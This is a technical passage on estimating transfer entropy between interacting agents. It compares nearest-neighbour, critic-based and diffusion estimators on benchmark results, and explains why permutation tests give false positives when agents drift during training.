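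**Scaling.** Changing the units of a variable has no effect on the true transfer entropy, but it can ruin the estimate. Suppose the units of x are so small that even neighbouring values of x are further apart than the extremes of y and y′. Then x alone determines ε. For every triple n_yx is K − 1, and the other two counts are N − 1, so the contribution is

ψ(K) + ψ(N) − ψ(N) − ψ(K) = 0

The estimate is zero no matter how strong the influence is, and the same happens if y or y′ dominates. Dividing each variable by its standard deviation usually prevents this.

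**History length.** A single position is often not enough to predict where an agent is going. Wollstadt and colleagues use the example of a pendulum at its lowest point, which may be at rest or swinging either way. One earlier position is enough to tell which, but each added value also adds a dimension. They choose the number of past values, and the spacing between them, by how well those values predict the next one. Wider spacing covers a longer history with the same number of dimensions.

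**Sampling rate.** If someone recorded the continuous example only at every second step, the source's latest recorded value would be two steps old when the target's next value was recorded. The target responds only to the source's value one step earlier, which the recording would skip, so the true transfer entropy of the recorded data would be zero. Recording too often also causes problems, because successive positions of a slowly moving agent are almost identical and each new value adds very little information beyond the earlier ones.

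In a film of a bird, the nearest neighbour of its position in one frame is usually its position in the frame before or after. Such neighbours reflect how far the bird moves between frames more than how often it returns to that place, and they are not independent samples. The usual remedy is to ignore neighbours within a certain time of each point. Das and ten Wolde used the system's relaxation time as this cutoff, which is roughly how long the system's state stays correlated with its earlier state.

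The formula assumes that no two distances are equal, so data with many exact ties also need adjusting. Ver Steeg and Galstyan broke the ties by adding random noise of about 10⁻¹⁰.

### Pooling repeated runs

Wollstadt and colleagues pool data from the same moment across repeated runs. They look for each triple's neighbours among the triples from that moment in the other runs, and use the formula above but average over runs instead of over time. Gomez-Herrero and colleagues had worked out the theory earlier.

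Neighbours from separate runs are independent, so the investigator doesn't need to exclude any for being close in time. But a hundred runs give only a hundred triples at each moment, however long the runs are. If the investigator pools triples from adjacent moments to enlarge the sample, some neighbours will again come from the same run and need excluding.

### Too many dimensions

With one past step of each agent and one number per step, the estimator works in three dimensions, and with five past steps of each it works in eleven. With 1,000 evenly spread points, the box that had sides of 0.1 in three dimensions needs sides of 0.53 in eleven. A "neighbour" can then be half the range of the data away, and the density is hardly constant over that distance. Keeping the sides at 0.1 would take a hundred billion points, as many as there were combinations of bins.

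Theory gives a rate for a related estimator. Bonetti, Metelli and Restelli (2023), in *Causal Feature Selection via Transfer Entropy*, use a bound that Singh and Póczos proved for conditional mutual information. With probability at least 1 − η,

|Î − I| ≤ √[ (4C₁² / N) ln(2/η) ] + C₂ N^(−β/(β + d))

I is the true value, Î the estimate, N the number of samples and d the total number of dimensions. β, which is at most 1, describes how smooth the density is, and C₁ and C₂ are constants that don't depend on N. The first term bounds the chance variation and the second bounds the bias.

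With β = 1, halving the bias term takes 2^(d + 1) times as much data, which is 16 times as much in three dimensions and 4,096 times in eleven. The bound can't be used to work out how many samples are enough, because the constants are usually unknown and grow exponentially with the dimension. It applies to an estimator that smooths the data with a kernel, while Bonetti and colleagues describe the finite-sample behaviour of nearest-neighbour estimators as largely an open problem.

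In practice, the estimator's accuracy depends on how many dimensions the data really occupy. Ver Steeg and Galstyan tested it on three correlated normal variables with a known conditional mutual information of 0.357 nats, then added 149 coordinates of weak noise to each variable, with a standard deviation of 0.05. With 450 dimensions and fewer than 400 samples, the estimate was only slightly too low. The added coordinates barely affected the distances, so the data were still nearly three-dimensional. Standardising every coordinate, which is normally good practice, would have enlarged the noise twentyfold and probably ruined the estimate.

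Their Twitter data had a similar structure, because each user wrote about only a few of the possible topics. They turned each tweet into a list of numbers describing its topics, and measured how much one user's last tweet helped to predict another's next one. Some pairs of users had far more data than others, so they computed each estimate on random subsets of 100 triples and averaged the results, which made any bias from the sample size the same for every pair. Many of the strongest links were between users who neither followed nor mentioned each other.

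### Very strong influence

The estimator also fails when the target follows the source very closely. The formula itself shows why. The K − 1 points that are closer than ε in the full space are also closer than ε in the smaller ones, so n_y′y and n_yx are at least K − 1, while n_y is at most N − 1. No estimate can therefore exceed

ψ(N) − ψ(K) ≈ ln(N / K)

With 1,000 triples and K = 4, the estimate cannot exceed 5.65 nats, whatever the data. Reaching a true value of T nats requires at least about K × e^T triples, so the number of triples needed grows exponentially with T.

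If the noise in the continuous example has a standard deviation of 0.001 instead of 1, the true transfer entropy T is 6.91 nats. The ceiling only reaches that value at about 3,500 triples, and an accurate estimate requires far more. The triples lie in a thin sheet where y′ is almost equal to x. Unless the boxes are about as small as the sheet is thick, they are mostly empty space and the estimate is too low. The sheet extends in two directions, x and y, so the number of triples needed grows roughly as e^(2T) and runs into the millions here.

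If the target copies a continuous value exactly, the true transfer entropy is infinite and the estimate keeps rising as the log gets longer. Ver Steeg and Galstyan's estimate for one very strongly linked pair of Twitter users rose quickly as they added samples. They studied strong dependence again with Gao in 2015, and Das and ten Wolde cite that work to explain some of their own results.

### Comparison with exact values

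Das and ten Wolde developed *path weight sampling* to compute transfer entropy when the system's equations are known. With two agents and no hidden variables, it works as follows:

1. Simulate many pairs of source and target trajectories.
2. At each step, calculate the probability of the target's next value given both pasts.
3. Keep the target's trajectory fixed and simulate many other source trajectories alongside it. Weight each one by how probable it makes the target's values so far.
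4. Average the probability of the target's next value over these weighted trajectories. This gives its probability given the target's own past alone.
5. Take the logarithm of the first probability divided by the second, and average over all the pairs.

The algorithm occasionally drops trajectories with very low weights and duplicates those with high weights. Without this step, the computation required would grow exponentially with trajectory length. If other variables affect the target, the algorithm must also simulate them and average over them.

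The method provides a true value for testing other estimators, but it can't analyse a log from an unknown system. Someone who can query both agents' policies and simulate their environment could in principle use it directly.

Das and ten Wolde tested a linear system of two variables and a nonlinear system of three. In the nonlinear system, two of the variables suppress each other and flip between high and low values. The table gives transfer entropy in hundredths of a nat per unit of time, with error bars of two standard deviations.

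| Method | Linear system | Nonlinear system |
|---|---|---|
| Path weight sampling | 3.98 ± 0.06 | 4.23 ± 0.10 |
| Formula for normal variables | 3.90 ± 0.33 | 5.33 ± 0.46 |
| Nearest neighbours, long history | 5.82 ± 0.07 | 2.25 ± 0.04 |
| Nearest neighbours, one past step | 8.98 ± 3.39 | 2.61 ± 3.48 |

With long histories, the nearest-neighbour estimate was 46 per cent too high in one system and 47 per cent too low in the other, so no standard correction would fix both. Its error bars were tiny, so repeating the analysis would not have revealed the problem. The estimate took 76 hours of processor time for the linear system, compared with 1.9 hours for path weight sampling.

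The results in the table came after an extensive search for good settings. In the nonlinear system, using every simulated time step gave negative rates, even when Das and ten Wolde extrapolated to an infinite amount of data. They attribute this to the strong correlation between successive steps. Keeping fewer steps raised the estimate to a peak at about one step in 50, after which it declined towards zero. The estimate still depended on the history length at the peak, and stabilised only when they kept one step in 100, which probably missed some of the real influence between recorded steps.

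Das and ten Wolde also mention an argument that the size of a nearest-neighbour estimate depends so much on its settings that the estimate may be reliable only for testing whether there is any influence. Such a test has to use the same settings for the surrogates as for the real data.

These cases were demanding, with histories of up to 2,400 time steps in the linear system. Most of the error in that system's estimate with one past step, which looks like the worst in the table, comes from the short history. The exact one-step value is 9.9 according to Das and ten Wolde's formula, well within the estimate's error bars. The bars are wide because the influence is only about a thousandth of a nat per time step. In the continuous example, it is 0.347 nats per step, and one past step is enough history.

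## What do neural estimators of transfer entropy gain, and where do they fail?

Counting and nearest-neighbour methods struggle with long histories because they estimate the target's behaviour separately for each history or small region. A neural network can apply what it learns from one history to others. In the discrete example with five past steps of each agent, a frequency table needs 992 extra probabilities to include the source. A logistic regression, which is a single-layer network, needs only five extra weights, one for each past source action, and can still represent the target's rule exactly. By the log-likelihood theory of Barnett and Bossomaier, the bias of its transfer entropy estimate with 100 triples is only 5/200 nats, or 0.036 bits.

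The saving is available only if the model can express the pattern. If the target's action were the exclusive-or of the source's last two actions, a logistic regression would find no influence no matter how long the log was. A larger network could learn that rule, but it would also fit more chance patterns.

Neural estimators differ mainly in what they train the network to do. Some train it to tell real data from reference data, some to predict the target's next value, and some to remove noise from that value. All of them give the right answer with a perfect network and exact averages, but they fail in different ways when the network is imperfect or the averages are approximate.

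### Scoring real data against shuffled data

Belghazi and colleagues introduced MINE, the mutual information neural estimator, in 2018. It uses a formula by Donsker and Varadhan for the KL divergence:

D(p ‖ q) = max over f of { E_p[f] − ln E_q[e^f] }

Here f gives every data point a score, and E_p and E_q are averages over p and q. The expression never exceeds the true divergence, whatever f is, and the best f is ln(p/q) plus any constant. In MINE, f is a network called the *critic*. For mutual information, p describes real pairs of source and target actions, and q describes pairs in which the two are independent, which an investigator can make by shuffling.

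In the discrete example, the target's action matches the source's last one in 75 per cent of real pairs and 50 per cent of shuffled pairs. If the critic gives matches a score of a and mismatches a score of 0, the expression becomes

0.75a − ln(0.5eᵃ + 0.5)

This is 0.094 nats for a = 0.5 and 0.066 nats for a = 2. It peaks at a = ln 3, where it equals the true value of 0.131 nats (0.189 bits).

With a finite sample, the estimate can exceed the true value. A critic that memorises the real pairs in a continuous dataset could score each of them 100 and every shuffled pair 0, so the estimate on the training data would be 100 nats regardless of the true value. Testing the critic on new data reveals this overfitting, although taking the logarithm of a noisy average still adds a small upward bias.

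For transfer entropy, the target's past has to come in as well. One way is to train two critics and subtract:

T(X→Y) = I(Y′; X past, Y past) − I(Y′; Y past)

Another method, CCMI, needs only one critic. It builds its reference data by keeping each triple's target past and replacing its source history with one from another triple with a similar target past. This requires close matches, which are hard to find when the target's past has many dimensions.

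### Why TREET can give negative values

Luxembourg, Tsur and Permuter (2024), in *TREET*, used transformers as critics. Transformers are the type of network behind current language models, and they can weigh many past steps at once. The reference data replace the target's next value with one drawn uniformly from the range of the data. With r for this uniform distribution, and each divergence averaged over the histories,

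T(X→Y) = D( p(y′ | y, x) ‖ r ) − D( p(y′ | y) ‖ r )

Two transformers estimate the two divergences, each by maximising the Donsker–Varadhan expression. (Luxembourg and colleagues also count the source's action in the same step as the target's.)

With exact averages, each maximum is a lower bound on its own divergence, but the difference between the two maxima can be above or below the transfer entropy T. If the transformer with the source falls short of its divergence by e₁ and the one without it by e₀, the estimate is T − e₁ + e₀, which has the same form as the held-out gain of a behaviour model. The estimate is negative when e₁ is larger than T + e₀.

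In the continuous example, if r is uniform between −5 and 5 and we ignore the 0.04 per cent of target values outside that range, the divergence is 0.884 nats with the source and 0.537 without it. The difference is the true transfer entropy, 0.347 nats. If the transformer with the source captures only 60 per cent of its divergence and the one without the source captures all of it, the estimate is −0.007 nats. If only the transformer without the source falls short, again capturing 60 per cent, the estimate is 0.562 nats.

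Luxembourg and colleagues prove that the estimate converges to the true value as the log grows, if the process is stationary and ergodic (one long run shows everything in its typical proportions). The theorem doesn't give the required log length. They tested the method on communication channels with known capacity. One channel adds normal noise to a signal of equal power, as in the continuous example but with the response in the same step. The estimate for this channel matched the theoretical value. Errors grew as the signal gained dimensions. In another test, the relevant information lay 100 steps back. The transformer detected it when its window was long enough, but training became unstable with shorter windows.

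### Rare events make the estimate unstable

Suppose the source sends one of a million equally likely messages and the target repeats it. The mutual information is ln 1,000,000, or 13.8 nats. With the best critic, only shuffled pairs that match contribute to the term E_q[e^f], and each shuffled pair has a one-in-a-million chance of matching. A sample of a thousand shuffled pairs will contain no match with probability 0.999.

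The problem grows exponentially with the amount of information. The best critic makes e^f equal to p/q, which averages 1 over the reference data. Its variance there is

Var_q(p/q) = E_q[(p/q)²] − 1 = E_p[p/q] − 1 ≥ e^I − 1

where I is the true mutual information. The last step holds because the logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms. With N reference pairs, the standard error of the average is therefore at least √((e^I − 1)/N). For N = 1,000, this is 0.063 if the target exactly copies one of five equally likely actions, and about 32 in the message example. The quantity being averaged should come out at 1 in both cases.

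Song and Ermon's SMILE estimator reduces the variance by clipping the critic's scores to a fixed range, but clipping adds bias. In *Accurate Estimation of Mutual Information in High Dimensional Data*, Abdelaleem, Martini and Nemenman (2025) tested SMILE on data with 8 bits of mutual information, and it overestimated badly as the sample grew. InfoNCE, another critic-based estimator, trains the critic to pick each item's real partner out of a batch. It is more stable, but its estimate can't exceed the logarithm of the batch size, which is 7 bits for a batch of 128.

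### The most that a lower bound can guarantee

McAllester and Stratos (2020), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, proved that better critics can't solve this problem. Suppose a procedure turns N independent samples into a number B, and B is at most the true mutual information with probability at least 0.99, whatever the distribution. Then for every distribution and any N of at least 50,

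B ≤ 2 ln N + 5 nats

with probability at least 0.96. The theorem covers every method with such a guarantee, neural or not. It applies to transfer entropy too, because mutual information is the special case with no target history.

The proof relies on the difficulty of telling from a small sample how many outcomes are possible. N draws from 100N² equally likely outcomes contain no repeats with probability 0.995. Draws from a far larger set also almost always contain no repeats, so the two samples look the same. The smaller set has an entropy of ln(100N²) = 2 ln N + 4.6 nats, and mutual information can't exceed entropy. A lower bound that must hold for the smaller set therefore can't exceed this value for the larger one.

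The limit doesn't matter for single actions. An agent with five actions has at most ln 5 = 1.6 nats of entropy per step, while the limit is 18.8 nats for 1,000 samples. But a sequence of twelve such actions, treated as a single variable, can carry up to 19.3 nats, and three words from a vocabulary of 1,000 can carry up to 20.7. A million samples would raise the limit only to 32.6 nats, which is still less than a message of five such words can carry. Splitting a message into parts doesn't help, because guaranteed bounds on the parts would add up to a guaranteed bound on the whole, which is subject to the same limit.

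An estimate above the limit can still be accurate, but it can't come with a guarantee without assumptions about the distribution. The convergence theorem for TREET is compatible with this, since the amount of data it requires can depend on the process. McAllester and Stratos found an error in Belghazi and colleagues' proof that the number of samples MINE needs grows only polynomially.

### Subtracting two losses

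McAllester and Stratos recommend giving up the guarantee and taking the difference between the average losses of two predictors, one with the source and one without it, as in the held-out gain. Each loss is a logarithm, so a rare event adds a moderate amount to the average instead of dominating it. If losses have a maximum, the sampling error of each average shrinks in proportion to 1/√N even when the information is large.

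In the message example, a predictor that doesn't see the source has a loss of 13.8 nats, and one that sees it and has learned to copy has a loss near zero. A thousand new samples are plenty to measure both losses. But we can't rule out a better predictor that doesn't use the source, because the messages might follow a simple rule that nobody has noticed. McAllester and Stratos point out that a lower bound on entropy amounts to a proof that no model, however intelligent, could predict better than that bound.

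McAllester and Stratos compared the methods on pairs of 128-dimensional normal variables, with 128 new samples at each of 3,000 training steps. For true mutual information of 4.13, 18.41 and 106.29 nats, the difference between the predictors' losses gave 4.19, 18.38 and 104.18, while MINE gave 2.57, 9.38 and 34.56. The predictors had an advantage because they assumed a normal distribution, although assuming a logistic one worked about as well. McAllester and Stratos also tuned every method's settings to bring its estimate as close as possible to the true value, which an investigator can't do with real data.

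On text, the method gave 54.7 bits for pairs of English and German sentences that translate each other, and −2.6 bits after the pairs were shuffled. The true value for shuffled pairs is zero, so the −2.6 bits gives some idea of the error.

Cross-entropy estimators suit discrete actions, because a predictor can output a probability for each action. Continuous targets require either assuming a shape for the distribution or sorting the values into bins. *ATEMPO* (Andrews, Kontras and colleagues, 2026) tested one such estimator, NJEE, with eight bins. Its average estimate was too low in all seven simulated systems, by 18 to 57 per cent.

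### Comparing predictions of noise

Diffusion estimators use a method from image generators, which learn to remove noise from pictures. The investigator mixes random noise into the target's next value and trains a network to predict the noise. If the source influences the target, the source's past helps the network predict the noise.

Let ε be standard normal noise, and let s run from 1 (no noise) to 0 (only noise). The noisy value is

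u = √s · y′ + √(1 − s) · ε

Let ε̂₁ be the best prediction of ε from u and both agents' pasts, and ε̂₀ the best prediction from u and the target's past alone. Then

T(X→Y) = ½ ∫₀¹ E[(ε̂₁ − ε̂₀)²] / (s(1 − s)) ds

In the continuous example, both predictions have exact formulas:

ε̂₁ = √(1 − s) · (u − √s · x)

ε̂₀ = √(1 − s) · u / (1 + s)

Their mean squared difference is s(1 − s)/(1 + s), so

T(X→Y) = ½ ∫₀¹ 1/(1 + s) ds = ½ ln 2 = 0.347 nats

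which is the true value.

The TENDE estimator of Galeano Muñoz and colleagues uses a single network for both predictions and hides the source's past for one of them. Any error that the two predictions share cancels. The formula averages squares, so the estimate can't be negative. When there is no influence, random differences between the two predictions therefore push it above zero. (Galeano Muñoz and colleagues also tested versions that subtract two separate estimates, which can go negative.)

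The estimator is neither an upper nor a lower bound on transfer entropy, so the theorem of McAllester and Stratos doesn't apply to it. For the same reason, a high estimate doesn't guarantee strong influence.

The method needs continuous values, so Andrews and colleagues added a little random noise to a target that had only four possible values. For agents with only a few actions, a classifier that outputs probabilities is simpler.

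### One network for all history lengths

TENDE needs a new network for each combination of history lengths. Six source lengths and three target lengths require 18 networks, and studying how influence changes over time multiplies that number.

Andrews and colleagues' estimator, ATEMPO, covers all of these with one diffusion network. For each training example, they draw a source history length k and a target history length l at random. The network receives the longest histories with the older steps blanked out, a mask marking the missing steps, and the example's position in the recording. After training, the investigator can choose any k, l and moment, and compare the network's noise predictions with and without the last k source steps.

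This makes it easy to find out when the source's influence arrives. Write T(k, l) for the transfer entropy at the chosen history lengths. The information added by the source's action k steps back is

δ(k) = T(k, l) − T(k − 1, l)

In the discrete example, δ(1) is 0.189 bits and every other δ is zero. When one network estimates both terms of δ, their errors are similar and partly cancel in the subtraction, whereas errors from separate networks are nearly independent, so their variances add. In five simulated systems, the correlation between errors at neighbouring source lengths was 0.72 for ATEMPO and 0.05 for TENDE. The standard deviation of δ was 0.008 nats for ATEMPO and 0.026 nats for TENDE.

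### Tests on transfer entropy

Andrews and colleagues compared estimators on seven simulated systems with known transfer entropy. Two were simple, three had extra dimensions, and two had a form of influence that a linear method missed completely. The table gives the error as a percentage of the true value, with five runs per system.

| Estimator | Average error | Lowest error in any system | Highest error in any system |
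|---|---|---|---|
| ATEMPO (diffusion) | 8.3 | 3.7 | 13.4 |
| MINE (two critics) | 11.9 | 1.2 | 26.5 |
| TENDE (diffusion) | 16.3 | 2.5 | 34.6 |
| CCMI (one critic) | 24.0 | 2.8 | 79.4 |
| NJEE (cross-entropy) | 32.9 | 18.5 | 57.1 |
| Nearest neighbours | 56.0 | 2.1 | 93.1 |

ATEMPO had the lowest average error but was the most accurate method in only two of the seven systems. Its main advantage was that it never failed badly. Nearest neighbours needed no training and were slightly more accurate than ATEMPO in one of the simple systems and much more accurate in the other. All seven systems were roughly normal, with a single informative dimension, so they favour methods that suit such data.

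In another test, Andrews and colleagues paired a signal with text that described its next value. ATEMPO gave 0.52 nats for the correct text and 0.15 nats for the same text in shuffled order, where the true value is zero. Taking the 0.52 at face value might therefore overstate the influence considerably, so neural estimates also need to be compared with surrogates.

Galeano Muñoz and colleagues tested TENDE on two systems with 500 to 10,000 time steps, using five new datasets for each setting. One system was linear, and in the other the target responded to the source only when the target's own last value was above a threshold. TENDE's estimates approached the true values as the data grew. The researchers then made the problem harder by adding 35 noise variables to each agent or by combining 35 independent copies of the system. The table gives results in nats for 10,000 steps, with a range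 across the four versions of TENDE.

| Test | True value | TENDE | MINE | TREET | Nearest neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear system, added noise | 0.13 | 0.20 to 0.25 | 0.06 | −1.53 | 0.00 |
| Same, reverse direction | 0 | 0.05 to 0.07 | 0.00 | −3.02 | 0.00 |
| Threshold system, added noise | 0.42 | 0.20 to 0.36 | 0.15 | −3.52 | 0.02 |
| Linear system, 35 copies, reverse direction | 0 | 0.20 to 0.39 | −0.05 | −0.69 | 0.52 |
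| Threshold system, 35 copies | 14.53 | 4.65 to 6.94 | 0.92 | −0.63 | 0.81 |

TREET's negative values are much too far below zero to be chance variation around a small true value, so they must come from unequal errors in the two terms it maximises. The other methods ran with default settings, and tuning might have helped some of them.

TENDE detected influence that nearest neighbours missed almost entirely, but it got the amount wrong. In the linear system with added noise, its estimates were about 1.6 to 2 times the true value. Galeano Muñoz and colleagues say that all versions correctly found no influence in the reverse direction of the 35 copies, where the estimates were 0.20 to 0.39 nats. That is small compared with the true 4.47 nats in the forward direction, but more than the influence in a single copy. With 50,000 steps, TENDE's estimates for the 35 threshold systems rose to between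 10.3 and 10.9 nats, still well short of the true 14.53, while MINE reached only 1.24.

Training is also slow. TENDE took about 20 minutes on a data-centre graphics processor to estimate transfer entropy in both directions between two one-dimensional series of 10,000 steps each. Retraining it on 99 surrogates for a permutation test would take about 33 hours.

### Are neural estimators better than simple ones?

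*Towards Diverse and Comprehensive Benchmarks for Mutual Information Estimation* (Foresti, Franzese and colleagues, 2026) compared nearest-neighbour, critic-based and diffusion estimators and found that none was best everywhere. The tests used independent samples with known mutual information, so the results apply only indirectly to transfer entropy. In one set of tests, the variables had one to three dimensions and the true mutual information ranged from 0 to 10 nats, with ten runs for each setting.

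In these low dimensions, nearest-neighbour estimators were more accurate than critic-based ones, especially when the true value was high. They also needed less time and memory, and Foresti and colleagues see little practical reason to prefer critics in this setting. More data helped the critic-based estimators little. With 64 units per hidden layer, MINE's average error fell from 1.67 nats with 500 samples to 1.36 with 10,000.

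Diffusion estimators performed best with many dimensions and high mutual information, but they needed the most data and tended to overestimate when they had too little. Two of the researchers also helped develop TENDE, which makes this finding more convincing. One comparison makes every family look better than it would in practice, because it uses the family's most accurate estimate in each test, which an investigator can't identify without knowing the true value.

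In tests with images, nearest-neighbour estimators were too slow on raw pixels, but they did very well in one test where a separate network had first reduced each image to a short list of features. An investigator studying agents that navigate by camera could try the same compromise, but would miss any influence that the features leave out.

### When to trust an estimate

Abdelaleem and colleagues developed a procedure that can report failure instead of always returning a number. It works with any critic-based estimator of mutual information:

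1. Split the data at random into γ equal parts, for each γ from 1 to 10, and estimate the mutual information in every part.
2. During each training run, find the point at which the estimate on held-out data peaks, and use the training estimate from that point.
3. Increase the number of dimensions in the critic's internal representation until the estimates stop rising.
4. Plot the estimates against γ. If they lie on a straight line, extend the line to γ = 0, which corresponds to infinite data, and report that value with an interval. If they don't, report that estimation failed.

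The last step works because the largest term in the bias is often proportional to 1/N. Each part of the data has N/γ samples, so its bias is proportional to γ. In the discrete example with one past step, the plug-in estimator gives an average of 0.203 bits with all 100 triples and about 0.218 bits with two halves of 50. The line through these points reaches 0.189 bits at γ = 0. If the estimates followed a curve instead of a line, that would indicate too little data for this correction.

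One test of the procedure used pairs of 500-dimensional variables with a true mutual information of 4 bits. The variables were related only through ten hidden dimensions, which random networks had expanded to 500. With 256 samples, the estimate came very close to the true value. But when the same 4 bits were spread over 100 or 500 hidden dimensions, the basic estimates stayed far too low even with about 100,000 samples. The number of dimensions that carry the relationship therefore matters more than the number recorded. A target that reacts only to the source's position is a much easier case than one that reacts slightly to everything the source does, even if both cases involve the same video.

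The tests used independent samples. The steps of a log are not independent, so splitting the log by whole runs is safer if there are enough runs.

### Data that change over time

Almost all of these tests used simulated processes whose rules never changed. ATEMPO's position input is meant for processes whose rules do change, and Andrews and colleagues tested it on three recordings of 8,000 steps. Halfway through each recording, the delay between the source's action and the target's response increased from two steps to five.

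After training on a whole recording, ATEMPO found the right delay in every window, even those of 125 steps. A nearest-neighbour estimator, applied to each window separately, found it in 92 per cent of windows of 1,000 steps and 68 per cent of windows of 125. TENDE, retrained for each window, fell from 88 to 11 per cent between the same two lengths. ATEMPO had an advantage in this comparison, because its network learned from all 8,000 steps while the others had only the steps in each window. The method is designed to use the whole recording in this way, which works as long as the network can learn how behaviour depends on time.

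ATEMPO had more difficulty with gradual change. When the delay drifted through four values, ATEMPO identified the correct delay in six of eight windows, while the nearest-neighbour method did so in all eight. This is a single small test, but agents in training often change gradually too.

These changing recordings have no exact transfer entropy to compare with, so the tests can show whether an estimator finds the right delay but not whether it gets the amount of influence right. The changes also followed a fixed schedule, whereas agents that learn together change their policies in response to each other.

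## What happens to significance tests when the agents are still learning?

A permutation test can falsely indicate influence between two agents that never interacted, because both were changing while the log was recorded. Agents in training nearly always change. They start by acting mostly at random to find out what works, then explore less and less.

Suppose two agents, a source and a target, train separately. Each plays 1 with probability 0.5 in the first half of training and 0.1 in the second, and within each half every action is an independent draw. An investigator pools both halves into one log. When the source plays 1, training is more likely to be in its first half, when the target also plays 1 more often. After the target has played 0, its next action is 1 with probability 0.39 if the source has just played 1, but 0.19 if the source has just played 0. The transfer entropy of the pooled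 log is 0.021 bits, although the source has no influence in either half. Including the target's last action doesn't prevent this, because a single action is only weak evidence of the stage of training.

Ordinary shuffling spreads the source's 1s evenly over the log, so the shuffled source gives no information about the target and the surrogates have a true transfer entropy of zero. Both agents drift in the real log but only the target drifts in the surrogates, and this difference shows up as apparent influence. With 1,000 triples, the 5 per cent significance threshold is about 0.004 bits, low enough that the test will nearly always report influence. A longer log does not help, because it lowers the threshold further.

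### Testing agents from separate runs

Papadopoulos and Psannis measured how often this happens in two games. One is a social dilemma in which agents decide each round whether to contribute to a common good. The other is a coordination game in which they move along a corridor, and the payoff depends on how many arrive together. The agents learned by Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of how good each action is in each situation. They chose all their actions at random at first, and the share of random actions fell gradually, reaching 2 per cent at round 7,823 of 12,000.

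For each of 100 random seeds (numbers that fix a program's random choices), the researchers trained six separate groups and formed 20 ordered pairs of agents from different groups. That gave 2,000 pairs per game with a true influence of zero. They used a plug-in estimator with one past step and the Miller–Madow correction, and compared each estimate with 200 surrogates. A test at the 5 per cent level should find influence in about 100 of the 2,000 pairs. The table shows the percentage of pairs in which each method found influence.

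| Rounds analysed | Method | Social dilemma | Coordination game |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | Ordinary shuffling | 100.00 | 99.95 |
| All | Rotating the source's record | 100.0 | 98.2 |
| After round 8,000 | Ordinary shuffling | 3.05 | 11.80 |
| All | Shuffling within blocks of training time | 5.25 | 5.50 |
| All | Conditioning on training time | 5.05 | 8.55 |

With ordinary shuffling over whole runs, the test was significant for all but one of the 4,000 pairs. Papadopoulos and Psannis point out that the test is calculating correctly, because the pooled series do depend on each other through training time. But this dependence doesn't establish that one agent influences the other, which is what the investigator wanted to know.

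Dropping the first 8,000 rounds removed the exploration period and nearly all the false positives in the social dilemma, leaving a rate of 3.05 per cent. The rate was this low because the late agents hardly varied their actions, which left little variation from which to estimate influence, and not because the test is especially cautious. Artificial series with the same action frequencies and no drift gave a similar rate of 2.65 per cent.

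A shorter log also makes a test less likely to find anything, so the researchers compared three windows of equal length, 4,000 rounds each. In the social dilemma, the false-positive rate was 99.5 per cent in the first window, 6.6 per cent in the second and 3.05 per cent in the third. In the coordination game, it fell from 99.0 to 8.1 per cent, then rose to 11.8 per cent. A standard stationarity test found no drift in 95.7 per cent of the late series from the social dilemma, but in only 56.8 per cent of those from the coordination game. Seeds with more drifting series tended to have more false positives, so continuing drift probably explains part of the remaining error.

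### What kind of drift causes the error

Giving each agent its own exploration schedule, so that the agents don't change in step, doesn't help. In the social dilemma, the rate stayed at 100 per cent when agents started from different exploration rates, and also when exploration declined at a different speed for each agent. Keeping exploration constant from the start reduced the rate to 23.5 per cent, which is still far too high, because the agents' preferences also shift as they learn. For agents that learned with neural networks, the rate under constant exploration was 44 per cent.

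The error also occurs in data that no agent produced. Papadopoulos and Psannis generated pairs of independent sequences of 0s and 1s in which the probability of a 1 fell from 0.50 to 0.021, and the test found influence in all 2,000 pairs. When the probability stayed constant at the same average, the test found influence in 5.8 per cent of pairs. It also found influence in every pair whose probabilities drifted in opposite directions, and in 73 per cent of pairs whose probabilities rose and fell irregularly.

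False positives also occur with an estimator that does not rely on counts. In a version of the social dilemma with continuous contributions, a nearest-neighbour estimator found influence in 39 of 40 unconnected pairs. Conditioning on more variables did not help either. The false-positive rate stayed at 100 per cent with two past steps of the target instead of one, and with the actions of one or two other agents in training included. Those agents' actions are also poor indicators of the stage of training, and the surrogates still lack the source's drift.

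### Shuffling within blocks of training time

A better surrogate keeps the source's drift and removes everything else that could link the agents. Papadopoulos and Psannis divided each run into 32 blocks of 375 rounds and shuffled the source's actions only within each block, so the source still plays 1 often in early blocks and rarely in late ones. In the example with two halves, shuffling each half separately gives surrogates the same true transfer entropy as the real log, 0.021 bits, so the real log's value is no longer unusually high by comparison.

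Rotating the source's record fails because it pairs exploratory actions from early in the source's training with actions from later in the target's. The changes in the two agents' behavior during training then no longer line up as they do in the real log.

The blocks must be short enough that behaviour hardly changes within them. With four blocks, the false-positive rate in the social dilemma was still 78 per cent, and with eight it was 16.5 per cent. Every setting tried from 16 to 256 blocks gave between 2.0 and 5.5 per cent. The exact number of blocks isn't critical in this range, but each rate comes from only 200 pairs, which is too few to identify the best number.

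*Local permutation tests for conditional independence* (Kim, Neykov and colleagues, 2021) works out the theory of tests that shuffle data within blocks. Narrow blocks control false positives but can make real effects harder to detect, because each block contains less data. With more data, even a small drift within a block can become detectable and cause false positives, so a longer log may need narrower blocks. One solution the paper proposes is to shuffle within narrow blocks but calculate the test statistic in wider ones. Papadopoulos and Psannis go further and calculate it over the whole run.

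In *Local permutation tests for conditional independence: an adaptive binning perspective*, Chen, Hore and Barber (2026) extended this theory and proved a limit on the excess false-positive rate:

excess ≤ 4 Σₖ (mₖ − 1) × Δₖ(X) × Δₖ(Y)

Here mₖ is the number of samples in block k, and Δₖ(X) and Δₖ(Y) are the largest changes in the two variables' distributions within that block. For an agent with two actions, this is the change in its probability of playing 1. The changes are multiplied, so one agent's drift does no harm if the other is steady. The theorem assumes independent samples, but successive steps of a log usually aren't independent. The limit can also be very loose. With 32 blocks of 375 rounds and a change of 0.015 in both probabilities, the limit is about 11, which guarantees nothing because a probability can't exceed 1.

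Block shuffling corrects the test but leaves the estimate too high. In a sample of 400 unconnected pairs from the social dilemma, the median estimate was 0.0119 bits over whole runs, compared with 0.00014 bits after the exploration period. An investigator who wants to measure influence as well as test for it should at least subtract the average estimate from the block-shuffled surrogates.

### What the other remedies cost

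Conditioning on training time adds the block number, Z, to what the forecast already takes into account:

I(Y′; X past | Y past, Z)

The investigator also shuffles within blocks to get the surrogates. This method gave 5.05 per cent false positives in the social dilemma but 8.55 per cent in the coordination game. It was less sensitive than block shuffling alone, probably because it needs a separate frequency table for each block. With 32 blocks, including the source adds 64 probabilities to estimate instead of 2, and the extra chance variation hides weak influence.

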